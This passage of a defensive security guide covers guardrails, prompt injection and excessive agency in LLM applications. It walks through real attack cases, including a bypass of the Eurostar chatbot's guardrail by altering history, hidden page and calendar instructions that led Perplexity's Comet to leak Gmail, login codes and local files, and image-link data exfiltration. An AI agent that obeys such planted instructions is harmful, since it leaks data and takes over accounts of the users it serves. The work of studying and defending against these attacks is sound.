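The answer check limits how GDS can shorten the wait for users. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users liked a version that displayed the first part of an answer while the model was still writing the rest. GDS says this would require redesigning some of the guardrails. Presumably, a user could otherwise read a forbidden sentence before the check had finished.

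### Text that no guardrail receives

Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, documents a guardrail service that can check only the user's message and the model's answer. If a developer configures a check on tool output, the service rejects the configuration. This is better than silently ignoring it, because the developer learns that the check isn't running. So an email that arrives through a tool needs to be checked somewhere else.

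Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) shows how an attack can get past a guardrail that screens users' messages. The consulting firm built a travel assistant for holidays in Cornwall with this kind of guardrail, then added a false notice to one hotel's database record. When a user later asked an ordinary question about rooms, the assistant recommended only that hotel. Even a perfect check would have let the question through, because the question itself was harmless.

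A tester can look for text the guardrail doesn't check by using the same kind of nonsense word that traced the sources of the prompt. On a copy of the helpdesk assistant, the company sets the guardrail to block the word, and the tester plants it in each source in turn, including earlier messages and file names. If the word reaches the context window, the guardrail isn't checking that source. Planting the word at the end of a long document is also useful, because many classifiers accept only a limited amount of text. For instance, *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a study discussed below, cut off every input at 512 tokens, or roughly a page. The company can fix this by splitting long documents and checking each piece.

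Guardrails need to be tested with images as well as typed text. *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Kroll's account of its recent work, describes a retailer's application that read photographed receipts and issued refunds. Text placed on an image caused the application to approve a refund that should have gone to a human. A filter that checks only typed text would have missed those words.

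### What happens when a guardrail fails to answer

A guardrail can time out, crash or return something other than "pass" or "fail". When researchers used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-20B as a guardrail and set it to reason at length, it ran out of tokens before returning a verdict in about 20% of cases. If the helpdesk's code blocked a message only when this guardrail returned "unsafe", about a fifth of messages would go through without a verdict.

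To test this, the company can replace the guardrail with a stub that returns an error, nothing, or nonsense. The message should not get through in any of these cases. If it does, the fix is to let text through only on an explicit "pass", though an outage at the guardrail's provider would then stop the assistant too. The helpdesk could instead keep answering questions from its documents during an outage and switch off its tools.

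### A filter in place of a permission check

The main guardrail in Milliman's travel assistant checked whether a message was about travel. The security company DeepKeep tested the assistant through its public interface, without access to the code, and persuaded it to insert fake booking records, add a column to the hotels table and disclose the booking details of a supposed third party. Much of this took place in conversations about travel, which the guardrail was meant to allow.

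A better filter would make these attacks harder, but it would not fix the design flaw, which is that the assistant's database account could alter tables. No traveller needs that permission, so removing it would not take away any useful function. For bookings, the application should check in ordinary code whether the customer owns the record.

In some cases, no text filter can block an attack without also blocking a legitimate request. "Reset the password for m.okafor" is routine when M. Okafor types it and an attack when a colleague does. The messages are identical, so a classifier that receives only the text must give both the same score. Brauchler makes the general point that safe and dangerous inputs can overlap. A permission check can distinguish the two reset requests by consulting the login session.

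### The Eurostar chatbot

Eurostar's website has a chatbot for customers' general questions. Ross Donald of the British security firm Pen Test Partners examined it in 2025 under Eurostar's public programme for reporting flaws. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes Donald's four findings in detail.

The most important flaw concerned the guardrail. Hackaday's *Great Trains, Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) explains that a model keeps no memory between calls, so the customer's browser sent the whole conversation to the server with each new message. The server checked the content of messages and gave each approved one a signature, a code computed from the text with a secret key that stops matching if anyone changes the text. Checking every signature would have protected the conversation, but the server checked only the latest. A customer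 could therefore alter earlier messages in the browser and add a harmless new one, and the model would receive the altered text as approved history.

Donald used this gap to get the model's name and system prompt, his second finding. His third was that the system prompt told the model to write in HTML, the language of web pages, and the chat window displayed that HTML without removing anything dangerous. An altered conversation could therefore produce a fake link or a script that ran in the window. Testers call this cross-site scripting (XSS), or self-XSS when the script runs only in the browser of the person who planted it.

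The fourth finding was that the server accepted any value, even a plain word, as a conversation or message identifier, when it should have accepted only the long random identifiers it used itself. If the server also let customers open each other's conversations, a script planted in one could run in another customer's browser. Donald didn't test this, and Pen Test Partners said it didn't try to reach other people's conversations.

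One way to repair the guardrail is to check the entire history. Let *mᵢ* be message number *i* in conversation *c*, and *k* the server's secret key. The server computes

*sᵢ* = MAC(*k*, *c*, *i*, *mᵢ*)

where MAC, a message authentication code, is a standard function for signatures of this kind. Before each call to the model, the server recomputes *sᵢ* for every message and stops if any of them differs from the stored value. Including *c* and *i* prevents anyone from moving an approved message to a different place or conversation. It is simpler to keep the history in the server's own database and accept only the new message from the browser. In both designs, the guardrail should also judge the conversation as a whole, because messages that are harmless separately may not be harmless together.

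Donald recommends enforcing guardrail decisions on the server, validating identifiers and not displaying the model's output directly as HTML. It isn't publicly known how many of these changes Eurostar made. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the repairs before publishing, yet also quotes Donald as not knowing how Eurostar fixed the flaws or whether it fixed them all. Perhaps the testers found that their attacks no longer worked but couldn't see what Eurostar had changed, including whether it had changed the design.

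The argument over the disclosure got more attention than the repairs. Pen Test Partners emailed its report to Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and a reminder on 18 June but got no reply, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. The firm then messaged Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn on 7 July, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Eurostar directed the testers to the reporting programme they had already used, but it had meanwhile outsourced that programme and had no record of their report.

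A Eurostar security executive suggested that the researchers' persistence might count as blackmail. Donald replied that blackmail requires a threat and nobody had made one. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) adds that Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the first email. Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December 2025. Eurostar told City AM that it had addressed the issues promptly, which can be true only if the response time is counted from when Eurostar found the report.

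### Had the testers found a vulnerability?

D'Angelo argues that most of the Eurostar report doesn't describe vulnerabilities, which by his definition generally require a crossed security boundary and demonstrated harm. Eurostar said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that customer data sat behind a login. Getting past the guardrail therefore did little more than let Donald steer a public help chatbot with different text. The system prompt wasn't very sensitive either, since some companies publish theirs.

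D'Angelo accepts that the HTML fault is a real bug, but of low severity. He notes that HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, excludes self-XSS unless it affects other accounts. He would have been persuaded by access to another customer's chats, an unauthorised change to a booking, or a script running in somebody else's session.

Donald doesn't claim much more than this about the harm in 2025, and D'Angelo quotes him as saying the issues "weren't desperately serious". But he thinks the greater risk begins once companies extend chatbots to handle bookings, loyalty accounts and disrupted journeys, and the bots can reach personal data.

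D'Angelo is right about severity, because rating the guardrail bypass as critical would have misled Eurostar about what to fix first. But his definition suits a programme that pays outsiders for proven harm better than a penetration test, which should also tell the owner about structural weaknesses. The rules also kept Donald from producing the evidence D'Angelo asks for, because that would have meant trying to open strangers' conversations. Eurostar could have settled the question with two test accounts.

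The testers' argument about the future is stronger for some findings than for others. If Eurostar adds bookings to the chatbot and uses ordinary code to check that each customer owns the booking, bypassing the guardrail won't expose anyone else's journey. The bypass becomes serious only if Eurostar relies on the guardrail to protect bookings. The display fault and the unchecked identifiers are more worrying, because together they could expose other customers once anyone can open a stored conversation.

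Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* describes a similar case, in which a medical application displayed model output unsafely and never checked who owned a conversation. The testers combined the two faults, so a script planted in one user's conversation ran when another user opened it. A fair report on Eurostar would have rated these two findings low for the existing chatbot and required the company to fix them before connecting it to bookings. Repairs are also usually cheaper before other features depend on the design.

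### Kroll's test of an online pharmacy

Kroll tested a pharmacy chatbot that answered questions about medicines from a store of drug fact sheets and cited the sheets it used. A content filter blocked prompts that looked like attacks before they reached the model. Kroll's testers got past the filter and made the chatbot give inaccurate information about drugs.

Kroll doesn't disclose its method, the number of attempts or the repair, so the case can't show how strong the filter was. It does show that the application had nothing effective after the filter to stop a false answer. Citations help only if customers open the fact sheets. If ordinary code copied doses and warnings word for word from the cited sheet, a manipulated model could still choose the wrong sheet but couldn't change its doses or warnings.

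The risk also depends on whose chat the attacker can manipulate. Someone who manipulates their own chat mostly misleads themselves, as in the helpdesk matrix, though a screenshot could still embarrass the pharmacy. Other customers would be at risk if the attacker could plant text that their chats would retrieve. Kroll doesn't say whether its testers could do this.

### Retrieved documents can change a guardrail's verdict

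A developer who worries about poisoned documents might give the guardrail the whole assembled prompt instead of just the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the verdict. Five guardrail models judged 6,795 harmful questions from seven standard collections twice, first alone and then together with five passages from Wikipedia. The passages were the closest matches from a keyword search and contained no attack, so the right verdict was "unsafe" both times.

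The guardrails were three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two GPT-oss models that the researchers had adapted with a prompt. For a guardrail *g*, a question *x* and the same question with passages *x*′, the flip rate is the share of questions for which

*g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*′)

On average, 10.9% of verdicts flipped, with rates from about 3% to 24%. Llama Guard 4, the newest model in the Llama family, was the worst. About 72% of the flips changed a correct "unsafe" verdict to a mistaken "safe" one.

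The researchers also tested the guardrails on 54,179 responses that eight models wrote to the questions. The guardrails judged each response with and without the passages in their input, and 8.4% of verdicts flipped on average. The researchers labelled 150 of those flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and adding more made little difference. Verdicts on 1,569 harmless questions flipped about as often, but most of those flips corrected a false alarm. Encyclopaedia text seems to push these guardrails towards "safe" whatever the question. Telling the guardrails to ignore the passages reduced the flips somewhat, but for four of the five input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips made the verdict worse. Longer reasoning helped GPT-oss-120B by only about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers.

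She and her colleagues studied harmful requests rather than prompt injection, and only five models, so the exact rates may not carry over to the helpdesk, but the design lesson probably does. The application should check the question before adding any documents, and check each document separately for planted instructions. A guardrail that checks whether an answer agrees with its sources does need the documents, so a tester should measure its accuracy with real documents attached, since results on short test sentences may be misleading.

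### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose a guardrail detects 99% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a company receives a million messages and 100 of them are hostile, the guardrail catches 99 of those. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms are real.

In general, if *π* is the share of messages that are hostile, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged message is hostile is

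*tπ* / (*tπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

The result depends heavily on *π*. In the GOV.UK pilots, about 1.9% of questions were jailbreak attempts. At that rate, about two thirds of the same guardrail's alarms would be real. If only one message in 10,000 were hostile, the guardrail would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01% for even half its alarms to be real.

The consequences depend on how the company handles alarms. If a person spends one minute on each, reviewing the alarms from the million messages takes about 168 hours and finds 99 attacks. If the application blocks flagged messages automatically, it refuses about 10,000 harmless ones. An employee can often rephrase a refused message and get an answer, but a wrong refusal could matter more for a customer asking about the side effects of a medicine.

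Real guardrails often do worse than the example. The next table applies published rates to the same million messages.

| Guardrail | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attacks caught out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 |
| DeepKeep's firewall in Milliman's test | 94% | 4% | 94 | 39,996 |
| Best result in *From Detection to Decision* | 12.5% | 1% | 12 or 13 | 9,999 |

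DeepKeep sells the firewall and also ran the attacks on Milliman's assistant, so its figures may make the product look better than it is. The last row comes from *From Detection to Decision* (2026), which tested several prompt injection detectors on a mixture of public attack collections. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a small classifier, missed more than 90% at their default settings. The study concludes that none of the detectors was fit to block messages automatically at a low false alarm rate. The results are good evidence that detection rates measured on one set of texts can fall sharply on another, but poor evidence about any one company's traffic, because the mixture was artificial and 88% of it was attacks.

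Agents make false alarms harder to tolerate because they read so much text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tested detectors on the text that tools return to agents, counts how many tasks have at least one false alarm. If each tool result has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless tasks with 20 tool results will trigger at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). The study chose its 1% threshold using the same harmless texts on which it measured the detectors. As it acknowledges, this favours the detectors, since a company has to choose a threshold before it sees the traffic.

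Lowering a guardrail's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. Guardrail developers have chosen very different compromises. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that some, including Google's ShieldGemma series, wrongly blocked safe text far more often than they missed unsafe text.

Two guardrails in sequence can do better than either alone. Suppose a second check, as accurate as the first, examines only the 10,098 flagged messages. If its errors were independent, it would confirm 98 attacks and leave about 100 false alarms, so roughly half the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, both classifiers will often flag the same unusual but harmless message, so the gain will be smaller. Running the checks in sequence also saves money, because the expensive one runs on only about 1% of the traffic.

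### Are guardrails security boundaries?

Brauchler told the Black Hat audience that guardrails are statistical measures without hard guarantees and that "every guardrail can and will be bypassed". He compared them to web application firewalls, which search web requests for signs of attack. He described an alternate history of the web in which developers make such a firewall their first and often only defence, and the flaws in the websites behind it persist. Brauchler also says that many developers treat guardrails as a primary control, which lets users gain other people's privileges. In April 2026, he told Underhill (2026), in *RSAC 2026*, that the focus on guardrails draws attention away from how AI systems handle data.

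He doesn't want developers to remove guardrails. His talk describes them as defence in depth, extra layers that help when another control fails. So the practical dispute is over how much a company should rely on them.

Some recent evidence supports a low estimate of how well guardrails work. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested two widely available classifiers on 19 sets of files, each containing an attack on an agent. Neither flagged any of the 19, but both flagged all three blatant attacks used as a control. One of them, PromptGuard 2, gave its wrong verdicts confidence scores of at least 0.991 out of 1, so a company could not have found the misses by reviewing the uncertain cases. The test was limited because each classifier received a bundle of files cut off at 512 tokens and may not have seen some of the attack text. An application that passed whole files to the same classifiers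 would have the same problem.

Guardrails built with more resources work better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs that Anthropic built against universal jailbreaks, which are general methods for getting round a model's safety rules. The researchers measured how many serious weaknesses human attackers found per thousand queries. The most robust design, which they put into production, screens all traffic with a simple calculation on the model's internal values, then applies a check that uses more compute and considers the question and answer together. This design also used the least compute of the four, and the researchers judged its refusal rate on real traffic acceptable.

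CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* summarises December 2025 findings from Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested safeguards at many companies. Its testers needed longer to find a universal jailbreak than the few minutes it once took, but every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. This supports Brauchler's claim for skilled, persistent attackers, but also shows that guardrails can make such attackers work much harder.

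How many extra attempts a guardrail forces on an attacker depends on how many attacks it misses. Suppose an injected email fools the helpdesk's model 0.5% of the time, or once in 200 attempts on average, and the guardrail is equally likely to miss emails that fool the model and emails that don't. A guardrail that misses 6% of attacks would reduce the success rate to 0.03%, or once in about 3,300 attempts. One that misses 90% would reduce it only to 0.45%, or once in 222. The true benefit is probably smaller in both cases, because attackers adapt to the guardrail once they meet it. The stronger guardrail is very useful against a flood of careless attacks, but it is not enough when a single success would give an attacker the finance director's account.

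For some harms, though, a company has little protection besides a guardrail. No permission check can stop a chatbot from insulting a customer, because the chatbot must be allowed to send that customer text. GOV.UK Chat uses its answer check mainly for harms of this kind, which suits it because its documents are public and its model has no tools. An inappropriate or misleading answer is probably the main danger there. Brauchler argues that damage to reputation is not the greatest risk, and that is true of the helpdesk assistant with its reset tool.

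A tester can find out which harms only the guardrails prevent by switching them all off on a copy of the application and repeating the stub test. If the stub can now reset a colleague's password, the application was relying on a guardrail instead of a permission check, which is a design flaw even if the guardrail rarely fails. If the stub can only produce a rude answer, the company can reasonably rely on the guardrail to prevent that and measure how well it works.

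## What can go wrong when the application acts on the model's output?

A model's output is only text, so any harm depends on what the application does with it. Some of the components that receive the output, called sinks, are passive. A chat page displays whatever answer arrives, and an interpreter runs whatever code arrives. Tools are active sinks because the output determines which tool the application calls and with what values. Developers tend to think more carefully about tools, since displaying an answer doesn't seem like much of an action.

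### Running code that a model wrote

Suppose the helpdesk's developers let managers ask for charts of recent tickets. The model writes a short program for each chart, and the application runs it on the server that holds the password system's credentials. The model reads ticket titles to decide what to plot, and strangers can write those titles by sending email. A malicious title could lead the model to write a program that copies the credentials.

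NVIDIA describes running model-written code without enough isolation as one of the most serious and recurring problems its red team finds. Developers may start by running such code to draw plots, then extend the same function to arithmetic, database queries and data analysis. If the code isn't isolated enough, an attacker can use prompt injection to run programs on somebody else's machine, which is called remote code execution. NVIDIA warns that guardrails don't solve this, because an attacker can disguise a command well enough to get it past them.

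NVIDIA's main fix is to stop running the model's code. Instead, the model outputs a description of what the user wants, and ordinary code matches that to one of a fixed set of permitted functions. For the ticket charts, the options could be three chart types, five ways of grouping tickets and four periods. A tester can try all 60 possible requests with the stub. The drawback is that managers can't get charts the developers didn't foresee.

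If an application has to run new code, NVIDIA advises using a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the system. The chart program needs the ticket figures, but not credentials, a network connection or other users' files. A tester can make the stub output harmless programs that try to reach each of those three, and every attempt should fail. Even if they all do, a planted title could still produce a misleading chart.

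### Displaying links and images

In the helpdesk matrix, a stranger could use an image address to send an employee's conversation to an outside server. The security researcher Johann Rehberger publicly described this kind of leak in mid-2023, and NVIDIA still finds it. The browser requests an image as soon as the answer appears, so the data is sent without a click. A link can send the same data, but only if the user clicks it.

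For images, NVIDIA recommends a content security policy, a set of rules a website gives the browser about what its pages may load or run. The policy can allow images only from listed servers. Developers should choose the list carefully, because anyone who can read a listed server's request logs can still collect data sent to it.

The application can show a link's whole address before opening it, or display the address as plain text that the user has to copy. An employee may then notice an unfamiliar server, but she won't recognise her own conversation in a long string of encoded characters. NVIDIA also suggests removing links and formatting code from the model's output or, as a last resort, switching off active content entirely. If the helpdesk removed the model's links, it could still offer useful ones, because ordinary code already has the addresses of the documents it retrieved and can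 add them below the answer.

### How a medical assistant led to an administrator's account

The medical application that Quarkslab attacked was a client's live system. To protect the client, Quarkslab published the attack using a mock-up, which ran a custom model because the original was no longer available.

The testers started with an ordinary account. The application didn't limit how many prompts they could send, so they ran a ready-made collection through it and looked for odd responses. One response displayed an image, so a planted instruction could send out a patient's data. They then found that the page also ran a script contained in an answer, though at first only in their own chat.

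The testers used two further faults to reach other users. The application kept users logged in with a token stored in a cookie (a small piece of data the browser keeps for a website), and scripts on the page could read the token. The server also let any logged-in user open any conversation by entering its address. The page had no share button, but the addresses were predictable. When an administrator opened a link to the testers' conversation, the script in it could send the administrator's token to the testers, who could then take over the platform.

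| Fault | What it allowed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The page loaded images from outside servers | Sending out patient data | Allow images only from listed servers |
| The page ran scripts in the model's answers | Running a script in the reader's browser | Convert answers to harmless text before display, and forbid unexpected scripts in the content security policy |
| Scripts could read the login cookie | Copying the reader's login | Set the cookie so that scripts cannot read it |
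| The server did not check who owned a conversation | Opening the planted script in somebody else's browser | Check ownership on every request |

Quarkslab considers the unsafe display the most important fault to fix. Checking ownership would have blocked this route to the administrator, but a script could still arrive through a document that the assistant retrieved for somebody else. Protecting the cookie would stop a script from copying the login, but the script could still use the application while the administrator had the page open. Neither route would work if the page never ran scripts from answers, and this repair, like the other two, doesn't depend on the model.

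### The three parts of excessive agency

An application has excessive agency when its model can do more than the task requires. OWASP's 2025 list divides the problem into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The table applies each to the helpdesk assistant, assuming that its developers gave it a ready-made mail tool to read the support mailbox.

| Part | Excess in the helpdesk assistant | Repair |
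|---|---|---|
| Functions | The mail tool can send and delete messages, although the assistant only needs to read them | Provide a tool that only reads |
| Permissions | The reset tool's credentials work for every account | Limit each reset to the account in the login session |
| Autonomy | A reset runs as soon as the model asks for it | Wait until the employee presses a button |

If the company has 2,000 employees, an injection that controls the reset tool could lock out all of them. If the application takes the account name from the login session, the injection could lock out only the employee using the chat. The button protects her too, unless she presses it by mistake.

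Removing a function is the most dependable of these repairs, because no prompt can make the model use a tool it doesn't have. A tester can find functions to remove by comparing those available to the model with those that appear in the logs. If the assistant hasn't sent an email in three months, it probably doesn't need the email function. Permissions need a separate check, because a tool the assistant uses every day may still have access to far more accounts than it needs.

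### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described the original confused deputy in 1988. A compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory contained the company's billing file. A user who had no right to change that file told the compiler to save some output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The system should have checked whether the user had permission to write to the file, but it checked the compiler's permission instead.

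The reset tool has the same flaw if it checks only its own credentials. In an ordinary program, the fix is to check the rights of whoever made the request. That is harder with an LLM, because text from several people may have shaped the request. As the helpdesk matrix showed, checking an employee's rights doesn't stop a planted instruction from resetting her own password.

This confusion can also make audit records misleading. *Perplexity Comet*, a security assessment from the United Nations University, points out that an AI browser acts through its user's login, so other systems treat its actions as the user's. An auditor would then hold the user responsible for something a web page caused. To avoid this, the application should log which actions the model requested and which outside text was in its context window at the time.

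### Trail of Bits' audit of Comet

Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Its assistant, in a side panel, can read the current page and browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test it in April 2025, before launch.

The testers divided the product into two trust zones. One was the user's computer, which held her browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and the other was Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chats and agent sessions. The assistant's tools connected the two by fetching web pages, controlling the browser and searching its history. Text written by a stranger could therefore reach the model from a web page, and the model could send commands to a browser where the user was logged in to her accounts.

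Trail of Bits built several attacks along these paths. In each, the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent her Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The four techniques disguised the page's instructions as directions for summarising, a security check, a system message or a request from the user. Several worked better in combination.

In each attack, the page's content led the assistant to treat extra material as necessary for the task. That material included the user's mailbox, and the assistant passed on what it had read. The individual steps looked normal because a browser agent has to be able to open pages and submit text. The attacks depended on a design decision to let the assistant use the user's logins while it worked on a stranger's page. Summarising a public page doesn't require access to Gmail. A separate tool that fetched pages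 without the user's cookies would have reached only Gmail's login screen, though it couldn't summarise pages that require a login.

Trail of Bits made five recommendations to companies building AI products:

- Map trust boundaries and data flows from the start.
- Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate trust levels with different validation rules.
- Attack the system regularly with a library of injections, including attacks in several stages.
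- Give the agent only the permissions its main task needs, then check what it can actually reach.
- Apply validation, cleaning and monitoring to the AI's input, as for any other untrusted input.

The fourth does most to limit the damage after an injection succeeds. The first and third help a company find flaws. The second and fifth mostly make an injection less likely to work, at least if the same model still reads the outside text.

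Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch" and that Trail of Bits' threat modelling now informed its testing. Trail of Bits doesn't say which changes Perplexity made.

### What others found after launch

Comet launched on 9 July 2025 for subscribers to Perplexity's $200-a-month plan, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. On 25 July, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a similar attack to Perplexity. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe hiding instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Comet's assistant found her email address, requested a one-time login code, read the code in her Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over her Perplexity account.

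A browser rule called the same-origin policy normally prevents one website from reading another's data. The rule didn't help here because the assistant moved between sites with the user's logins, just as she could have.

Perplexity made an initial fix within two days, but Brave retested it on 28 July and found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone. After publishing on 20 August, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Chaikin and Sahib trace the flaw to Comet giving the model web content without distinguishing it from the user's request. Trail of Bits' second recommendation was meant to prevent this. Perplexity may have fixed the specific flaws found in the audit but not the broader weakness.

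*Is Perplexity Comet Safe?*, from the browser security firm LayerX, describes a different attack that needed only a specially written link and no malicious page. LayerX reported it on 27 August. According to Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025), the assistant could take data from connected mail and calendar accounts, and encoding the data got it past Comet's checks on outgoing information.

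On 1 October, Brave reported that Comet would follow instructions in screenshots even when the text was too faint for a person to notice. Chaikin and Sahib published this finding in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* on 21 October. The security company ActiveFence demonstrated hidden prompts that made Comet display phishing links in *Perplexing* (2025).

In June 2026, LayerX got several AI browsers to reveal credentials by presenting its requests as part of a game. The browsers included Comet and OpenAI's Atlas (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six tools that LayerX tested leaked data, and most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*).

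### What Perplexity disputed

PPC Land reports that Perplexity initially told LayerX it saw no security impact in the August finding and marked the report "not applicable". Valasys Media reports that Perplexity later said it had found the problem independently and patched it. Perplexity also reassessed ActiveFence's finding and classified it as more serious.

The company objected most strongly to research by SquareX, another browser security firm. In November 2025, SquareX said that Comet's built-in extensions (small programs that add features to a browser) could run commands on the user's computer through a little-documented interface. In its demonstration, a fake extension used this interface to launch ransomware.

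SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* quotes Perplexity calling this "fake security research". Perplexity argued that a person would have to turn on developer mode and install the malware by hand, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. Perplexity also said that users must consent before Comet runs local commands. SquareX replied that Comet never asked SquareX's researchers for permission, and that hijacking one of the real extensions would need less help from the user. Perplexity nevertheless added measures against the attack.

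Perplexity had a fair point about the demonstration, which began with malware already installed. It was still reasonable to ask why a browser extension could run local commands at all, because that access determines how much damage a compromised extension can do. In September 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Comet and four other products.

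### A boundary in code and two ways around it

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on the AI browser Comet, which Zenity reported on 22 October 2025. When a user asked Comet to accept a meeting, hidden instructions in the calendar invitation made it open files on her computer and send their contents to an outside website. Comet could open local files because ordinary browsers can. But in an ordinary browser the user has to go to the file herself, while Comet decided whether her request required opening one.

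Perplexity rated the flaw critical and wrote a rule in code to stop the agent from opening local file addresses. Zenity confirmed on 13 February 2026 that the original attack no longer worked. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, its researchers later got around the rule twice by writing the addresses in forms the filter didn't recognise.

Despite the two bypasses, a rule in code still has an advantage over a detector, because a missed form of address is a coding bug and a correct filter will block it every time. This filter apparently listed what the agent could not open. Allowing only ordinary web addresses would probably have stopped both bypasses, because the filter would have blocked everything else by default. Running the agent without access to the computer's files would be safer still, but users could no longer ask it to work with those files.

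A second version of the attack targeted the password manager 1Password. If the user had unlocked it in the browser, the hijacked agent could steal stored passwords or take over the whole account. Zenity (2026) says Perplexity fixed the underlying problem in the browser before publication, and quotes Zenity's co-founder Bargury calling it "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". Zenity sells security products for such systems, but its view fits the evidence from Comet, because the attack used functions that Perplexity had deliberately provided.

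### How far detection helped

Perplexity also tried to detect injections. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) describe a design that marks every tool that can return outside content and scans its raw output. The detector checks a long page in pieces, and one suspicious piece is enough to block the whole page. The application then replaces the blocked content with a neutral notice, so the agent can change course without reading the attack.

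The detector caught 84.1% of attacks in the researchers' own test set and missed about 16%. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* gives a detection rate of 91%, but this appears to be the paper's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of attacks and the share of harmless pages classified correctly. The Decoder considered even a 10% miss rate unacceptable.

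*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Perplexity and two universities, includes 32,187 attacked pages built from injections that Perplexity's browser agent encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Strangers are therefore planting instructions for agents on the open web, although the page count doesn't show how many users they harmed. The injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when left unchanged. When an automated attacker revised them using feedback from the agent, the average success rate was 78.79%.

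The researchers also trained new detectors that made fewer mistakes than general-purpose models. However, some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email, banking or company systems.

### Kroll's refund, voice and insurance assistants

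Kroll's published cases involve narrower applications than a browser. The table separates what its testers achieved from what they judged an attacker might achieve.

| Assistant | What Kroll demonstrated | What Kroll considered possible | Design decision at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Text on an invoice image got a refund approved without manual review | Significant financial loss | The agent that read the image also decided whether a person should check it |
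| Voice support | The agent verified callers by asking about past transactions; Kroll reports no account takeover | Disclosure of those transactions and takeover of accounts | The same agent had the answers, judged the caller and could reset the password |
| Health insurance | The assistant went beyond its intended guidance and produced a brochure containing malicious code | Theft of health data | The application accepted model output as active content in the brochure |

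Kroll doesn't say how its clients repaired these flaws, but each decision suggests a repair. In the refund application, the model could read the order number and amount from the image, and ordinary code could decide whether to approve the refund. The code would check that the order belonged to the customer, that the amount matched the sales record and that nobody had already refunded the order. Text on the image could still give the code false values, but it couldn't make the code skip the manual review.

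For voice support, Kroll concluded that the design fitted the client's tolerance for risk, because human call centres had used the same questions for years. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can ring an automated line many times, and a trick that works on its model may work on every account. A safer design would keep the transactions in a separate program that supplies one question at a time and checks the reply. The model would never receive the correct answers, and the reset tool would work only after the program had accepted the caller. Spoken replies are harder to match than typed ones, so more genuine callers might fail the check.

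The insurance assistant combined a user's coverage with public health information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to data and tools. Kroll warns that developers using MCP have to implement login and permission checks themselves, and that they often make mistakes. The fix for the brochure is similar to Quarkslab's. Ordinary code could insert the model's output into a fixed layout as plain text, so that any code in the output would be displayed but not run.

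### When human approval works

Human approval limits autonomy by making the application wait for a person before it acts. Chaikin and Sahib recommend it for sensitive actions. For example, they want the browser to ask the user immediately before sending an email. Perplexity's defences also include user confirmation, according to TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing*.

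Approval works well when the person knows what she asked for and can see exactly what will happen. An employee who wanted a summary and gets a button for resetting her password has good reason to refuse. If an injection produces a harmful request with probability *p*, and the reviewer refuses it with probability *c*, the harmful action runs with probability:

*p*(1 − *c*)

With *p* = 0.2% and *c* = 90%, that is 0.02%, or one attempt in 5,000. But *c* depends on what the reviewer can see. If the model writes the description on the approval screen, the same injection can make the model describe a harmful action as harmless, and *c* may fall close to zero.

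| Action awaiting approval | What the reviewer sees | Can she recognise an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Reset her own password | The account name, taken from the login session | Yes, if she did not request a reset |
| Pay a refund | The model's statement that the receipt is valid | No, because she cannot see the evidence |
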